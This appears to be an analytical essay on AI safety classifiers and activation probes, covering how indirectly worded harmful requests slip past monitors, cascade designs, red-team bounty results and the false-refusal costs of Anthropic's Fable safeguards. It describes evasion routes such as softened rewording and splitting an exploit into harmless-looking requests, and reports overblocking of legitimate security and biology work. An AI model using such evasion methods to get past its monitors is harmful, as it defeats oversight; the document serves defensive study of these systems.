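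| False positive limit | Linear probe: let through | Attention probe: let through | Latent Guard: let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 338 | 337 | 320 |
| 1% | 270 | 259 | 261 |
| 5% | 160 | 130 | 199 |
| 10% | 107 | 93 | 170 |

Raising the false-firing rate from 1% to 10% let the linear probe stop another 163 of the 344 harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful in this way, there would be roughly 1,900 extra false firings for each additional harmful request stopped. Even at the 10% rate, half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered scored below the threshold on the model's own harmfulness score, compared with 14% of those it refused.

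Combining monitors helped little. When either of two monitors could flag a request, each at its own threshold for a 1% false positive rate, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair's combined false positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate the best single monitor let through 116. When the combined rate was limited to 1%, no pair used this way beat the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133. All seven monitors together, also limited to 1%, let through 184. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

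### Is wording the cause?

Karne attributes this to models and monitors both treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. Gemma's harmfulness score is consistent with that explanation. The score, measured in standard deviations among harmless prompts, averaged 3.1 for indirect requests that Gemma refused and 1.2 for those it answered, with the 1% threshold at 2.1. The 344 requests scored an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer wording that Gemma answered than in blunt wording.

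The refusal score fell as well. At its own 1% threshold, it caught 94% of refused indirect requests and 27% of answered ones, compared with 66% and 24% for the harmfulness score. The harmfulness score therefore had no advantage on the requests that Gemma answered. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues, who had already seen persuasion lower the harmfulness score. Rewording removes the blunt phrasing of the original request, whereas suffixes and templates leave that request in the prompt, which may be why its harmfulness score can stay high.

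These readings are correlations, and the harmfulness direction came from only 200 examples. Gemma's activations might represent the harm in ways that this direction doesn't capture. Karne therefore ran a steering test on the text classifier Qwen3Guard, leaving the text unchanged but adding the average difference between the classifier's activations for blunt and indirect versions. At half strength, this raised the share of answered indirect requests that the classifier flagged from 26% to 91%, compared with 28% for random vectors of the same size. A vector computed entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 70%.

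Making activations look blunter is therefore enough to change this classifier's output, but the test doesn't prove that differences in bluntness are the only cause of the misses. The flagged share still reached 57% when Karne removed the classifier's harm direction from the push, but the push may still have contained other harm-related directions. The indirect versions can also use hypothetical framing or a pretext, and they are longer, with a median of 46 tokens compared with 32 for the blunt versions. Karne did not steer any activation monitor, and all the requests were single messages in English.

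### Retraining a classifier on different wordings

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on WildChat. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall on 24 other test sets |
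|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 23.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42.2 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46.1 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 97.8 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64.0 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 88.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55.3 |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 87.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52.4 |

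Training on the harmful versions alone nearly eliminated the misses, but the classifier began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of that side effect. Even in the last version, though, false firings on XSTest remained far above the original 0.4%, so the classifier missed fewer harmful requests but fired on more harmless questions that sound dangerous. The 1% limit on WildChat did not detect this increase.

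Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench to the training data for the fourth version in the table. False firings on XSTest fell by only about one point, while recall on the other test sets dropped from 55.3% to 44.1%, erasing the gain from retraining. OR-Bench's prompts are often indirect, like persuasive jailbreaks, so the classifier apparently learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe.

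Karne retrained Llama Guard 3 with similar results, but did not retrain any activation probes. Schwarz's probes recovered a lost distinction after training on matched pairs, which suggests the same approach could help a gate. However, Schwarz's pairs varied the requested action and kept the topic fixed, while Karne's varied the wording and kept the request fixed.

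## Evidence from deployed systems

A deployed gate receives harmful requests at their real rate, which test sets don't reproduce. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and allow. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, adds a probe that reads Claude's activations.

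### A cascade with two thresholds

In the version that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is still writing the answer. As long as the probe's score stays below a first threshold, τ₁, nothing happens. Once it passes τ₁, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange and produces its own score. The system then computes

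z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

and refuses if z_final exceeds a second threshold, τ₂.

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means a 50% estimated probability of harm. If τ₂ is zero and the probe's score is 2 (88%), the exchange can continue only if the second classifier's score is below −2.4 (about 8%). A slightly negative score from the second classifier is therefore not enough to offset a high probe score.

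Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe in the final decision because it makes somewhat different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

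The first threshold, τ₁, determines how much compute the system uses. It also limits recall, because harmful exchanges that score below τ₁ never reach the second classifier. The second threshold, τ₂, determines how many exchanges the system refuses. In an earlier cascade with a small language model as its first stage, Cunningham and colleagues set τ₁ low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples. They set τ₂ so that the second stage, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

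A cascade uses c + e times as much compute as running the second classifier on all traffic, where c is the first stage's compute relative to the second's and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The earlier cascade had a c of about 1/3 and an e of about 10%, for a total of 0.43. A probe adds almost no compute because Claude has already computed the activations, so with 5.5% of traffic escalated the total is about 0.055. This is an eightfold reduction from the earlier cascade, which matches the reported figure.

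### Why the probe averages over tokens

A system that checks an answer as it is written stops at the first score above the threshold, so one stray token can end a harmless response. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it. A token that scores +10 among neighbors at −5 gets an average of (10 − 75) / 16, or about −4, and doesn't trigger anything. A harmful passage that scores +10 throughout still averages +10. In use, they replace the fixed window with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

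m_t = (1 − β) · m_{t−1} + β · z_t

Here β sets how quickly the average responds to new tokens. Performance was best with a smoothing window of about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer ones.

Another problem is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving those paragraphs low scores. If the same opening appeared equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, training would push its estimated probability of harm toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's training error in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed score, so a token at −5 gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of a token at +5. Low scores on a harmless opening then add very little to the total training error, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds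 a lot. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and using both reduced it further.

### Refusals on real traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, scoring real exchanges without changing what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

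The first Constitutional Classifiers had a reported rate of 0.38%, so the new system looks nearly eight times better. It compares less favorably with Anthropic's later systems. In this table, "last generation" means Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the 2025 design, and the exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together.

| System | Production traffic refused | Relative compute cost | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
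|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The 2025 design already refused only 0.073% of traffic in this implementation, so most of the improvement from 0.38% came before the probe was added. The cascade with a probe refused more traffic than the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. The refusal rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may not be meaningful.

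Thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused less of real traffic, 0.073% for the last-generation system and 0.038% for the exchange classifier. But a low overall rate can still mean frequent refusals for specialists. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and every refusal fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of biology requests. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku classifier did when both were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

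### Refusals and false refusals

The 0.05% includes correct refusals, and nobody can tell how many without labeling them. With π as the harmful share of traffic,

refusal rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

The overall refusal rate is about 0.05%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, correct refusals account for at most 0.01 percentage points of that rate, so at least four fifths of the refusals are false. If one in 2,000 is harmful and the system catches them all, none of the refusals are false. In both cases, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. A test with a few hundred harmless prompts could not establish nearly so low a limit, and this limit applies to the requests people actually send.

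Anthropic has not consistently distinguished false refusals from all refusals. In its announcement of the new classifiers, Anthropic described the earlier 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate on production traffic. Labeling a random sample of 400 refusals would give the false share to within about five percentage points, if the labels were accurate.

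### Red-team results

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could get past the classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the cascade that included a probe and found one such attack, which took 30 hours to develop. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail, whereas four attacks on the last-generation system did.

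The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the new cascade were no more robust than the last-generation system, red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the cascades with and without a probe could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the bounty rules and half of the questions before testing the cascades.

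A bounty program can miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. Participants attacking the cascade without a probe found no way to get full answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the program found a way, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### A wider margin on Claude Fable

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strict cybersecurity and biology classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a classifier fires on Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

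That figure isn't comparable to 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi treated the figure as roughly 5% of queries, which would be a much higher rate.

A lower threshold is also justified because a fallback answer harms an innocent user less than a refusal does. thezvi makes the related point, in defense of the policy, that if the alternative to Fable with strict classifiers is only the weaker model, users lose little by getting the weaker model some of the time.

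Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this overblocking a "safety margin". The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were unlikely to be dangerous. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

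After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks, measured some of the resulting loss in performance when Fable 5 returned on July 1. The model's score on a software engineering benchmark had fallen by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, while the fallback model, Opus 4.8, scored 45.3%. If Opus handled the affected tasks entirely, and those tasks were of average difficulty, the drop implies that about half of the benchmark went to Opus. Scores on professional services tasks barely changed.

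Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The new training data also taught the classifier to distinguish everyday health questions from research that could be misused, so this was more than a threshold change. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

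The side effects persisted in the next version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, share the same weights, so a difference between their scores reflects their safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber classifiers fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The fallback can also let harm through. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, so the harm occurred after the gate had fired.

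### What providers count as a false positive

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as part of the safety margin, and some benign requests by mistake.

High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. If Fable blocked a professional tester's legitimate request, Anthropic wouldn't count the block as a false positive, because its policy is to block such requests from the general public. The published false positive rate can therefore be much lower than the share of legitimate requests that the classifiers block.

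The number of false positives can also fall without any improvement in detection. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. For Fable 5.2, released in November, the published figures cover all blocks, both correct and mistaken. In early testing, total blocks fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false positives, but the block count alone can't confirm this.

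Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 comes closer to measuring a false refusal rate, because it uses labeled sessions. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models and had a language model identify the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Users of the older models may ask for different things than Fable users do.

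The system card also has labeled results for the models without their classifiers, on harmful and harmless prompts in seven languages. The intervention here is the system prompt of Anthropic's chat site, which includes safety instructions. All figures are percentages, and "missed harm" is 100 minus the published harmless response rate.

| Model | Missed harm: no system prompt | Missed harm: with prompt | False refusals: no system prompt | False refusals: with prompt |
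|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The system prompt reduced missed harms and increased false refusals on every model. On Fable, these refusals add to any that the classifiers cause. The absolute rates of missed harm are probably overstated, because Anthropic graded strictly and counted as missed harms some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

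### Complaints and access programs

The wide margin caused the most trouble for security and biology users. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the cyber and biology filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, though within Anthropic's rights. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. These reports show that false firings occurred in particular kinds of work, but not how often, because people who meet a block are more likely to write about it than people who don't.

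Anthropic handles professional users mainly by vetting them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, without joining the cyber program.

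Decision theory supports setting a higher threshold for vetted users. Harmful requests should be rarer among them, and blocking a legitimate request does more harm because they need the blocked capabilities for their work. The same detector can apply this higher threshold to vetted users and a lower one to the public. The public gate can then stay strict without stopping all professional work, although researchers who can't get verified still face its false refusals.

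### Which safeguards read activations

Much of the evidence on Fable concerns classifiers in general, and only some of them are known to use activations.

| Safeguard | Public description of how it detects harm | Stated to read activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ on Sonnet 4.5 | Linear probe, then a weighted sum with a text classifier | Yes |
| Cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 | Probe on all traffic, then a language model that decides together with it | Yes |
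| Biology safeguards on Fable 5 | Smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs | No |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards on GPT-5 (2025) | Fast topic classifier, then a more expensive check | No |

A "no" means only that the description doesn't mention activations, so the system may still use them. Google's probes are a "yes" because Kramár and colleagues write that their study informed probes deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks shows how a provider can correct an overly broad classifier, but it isn't direct evidence about activation gates.

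OpenAI's first stage checks whether content concerns biology at all, while Anthropic's weapons probe is meant to detect attempts to obtain harmful information. The probe on Fable 5.1 is closer to OpenAI's design, because it escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A topic filter sends more harmless traffic to the second stage, but it also catches requests that hide their harmful intent without hiding their subject.

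### Harms that nobody detected

Refusal counts don't include missed harms. A gate that never fires produces no false refusals, but it misses every harmful request. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a system that refuses 0.05% of all requests could be catching 95% of the harmful ones or only 20%, and its false refusal rate would differ only slightly between the two cases.

To measure recall, an operator has to look for harm in the traffic that the gate passed. At the same base rate, a gate that misses a quarter of harmful requests lets through one harmful request in every 40,000 requests, so reviewers would have to check about 400,000 random conversations to find ten. Reviewing only conversations that scored just below the threshold takes less work but misses harmful requests with very low scores. Anthropic's system card has a related weakness because it draws its examples of vulnerability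 discovery from traffic that monitoring probes flagged, so the sample excludes harmful requests that those probes missed. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on a broader test of harmful cyber requests, so that test cannot reveal remaining gaps.

Outside testers at Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a working end-to-end exploit from Fable alone. Four sessions did produce one with the help of a weaker model. In those sessions, Fable received only requests that looked harmless individually and did not reveal the overall objective. A lower threshold could have stopped these requests only by blocking more of the ordinary requests they resembled.

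Harm of this kind may be visible only across several requests. Fable 5.2's safeguards monitor usage for such patterns, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Enterprise customers who don't want Anthropic to store their data can get a version, still in private beta, that runs the monitoring on their own infrastructure.
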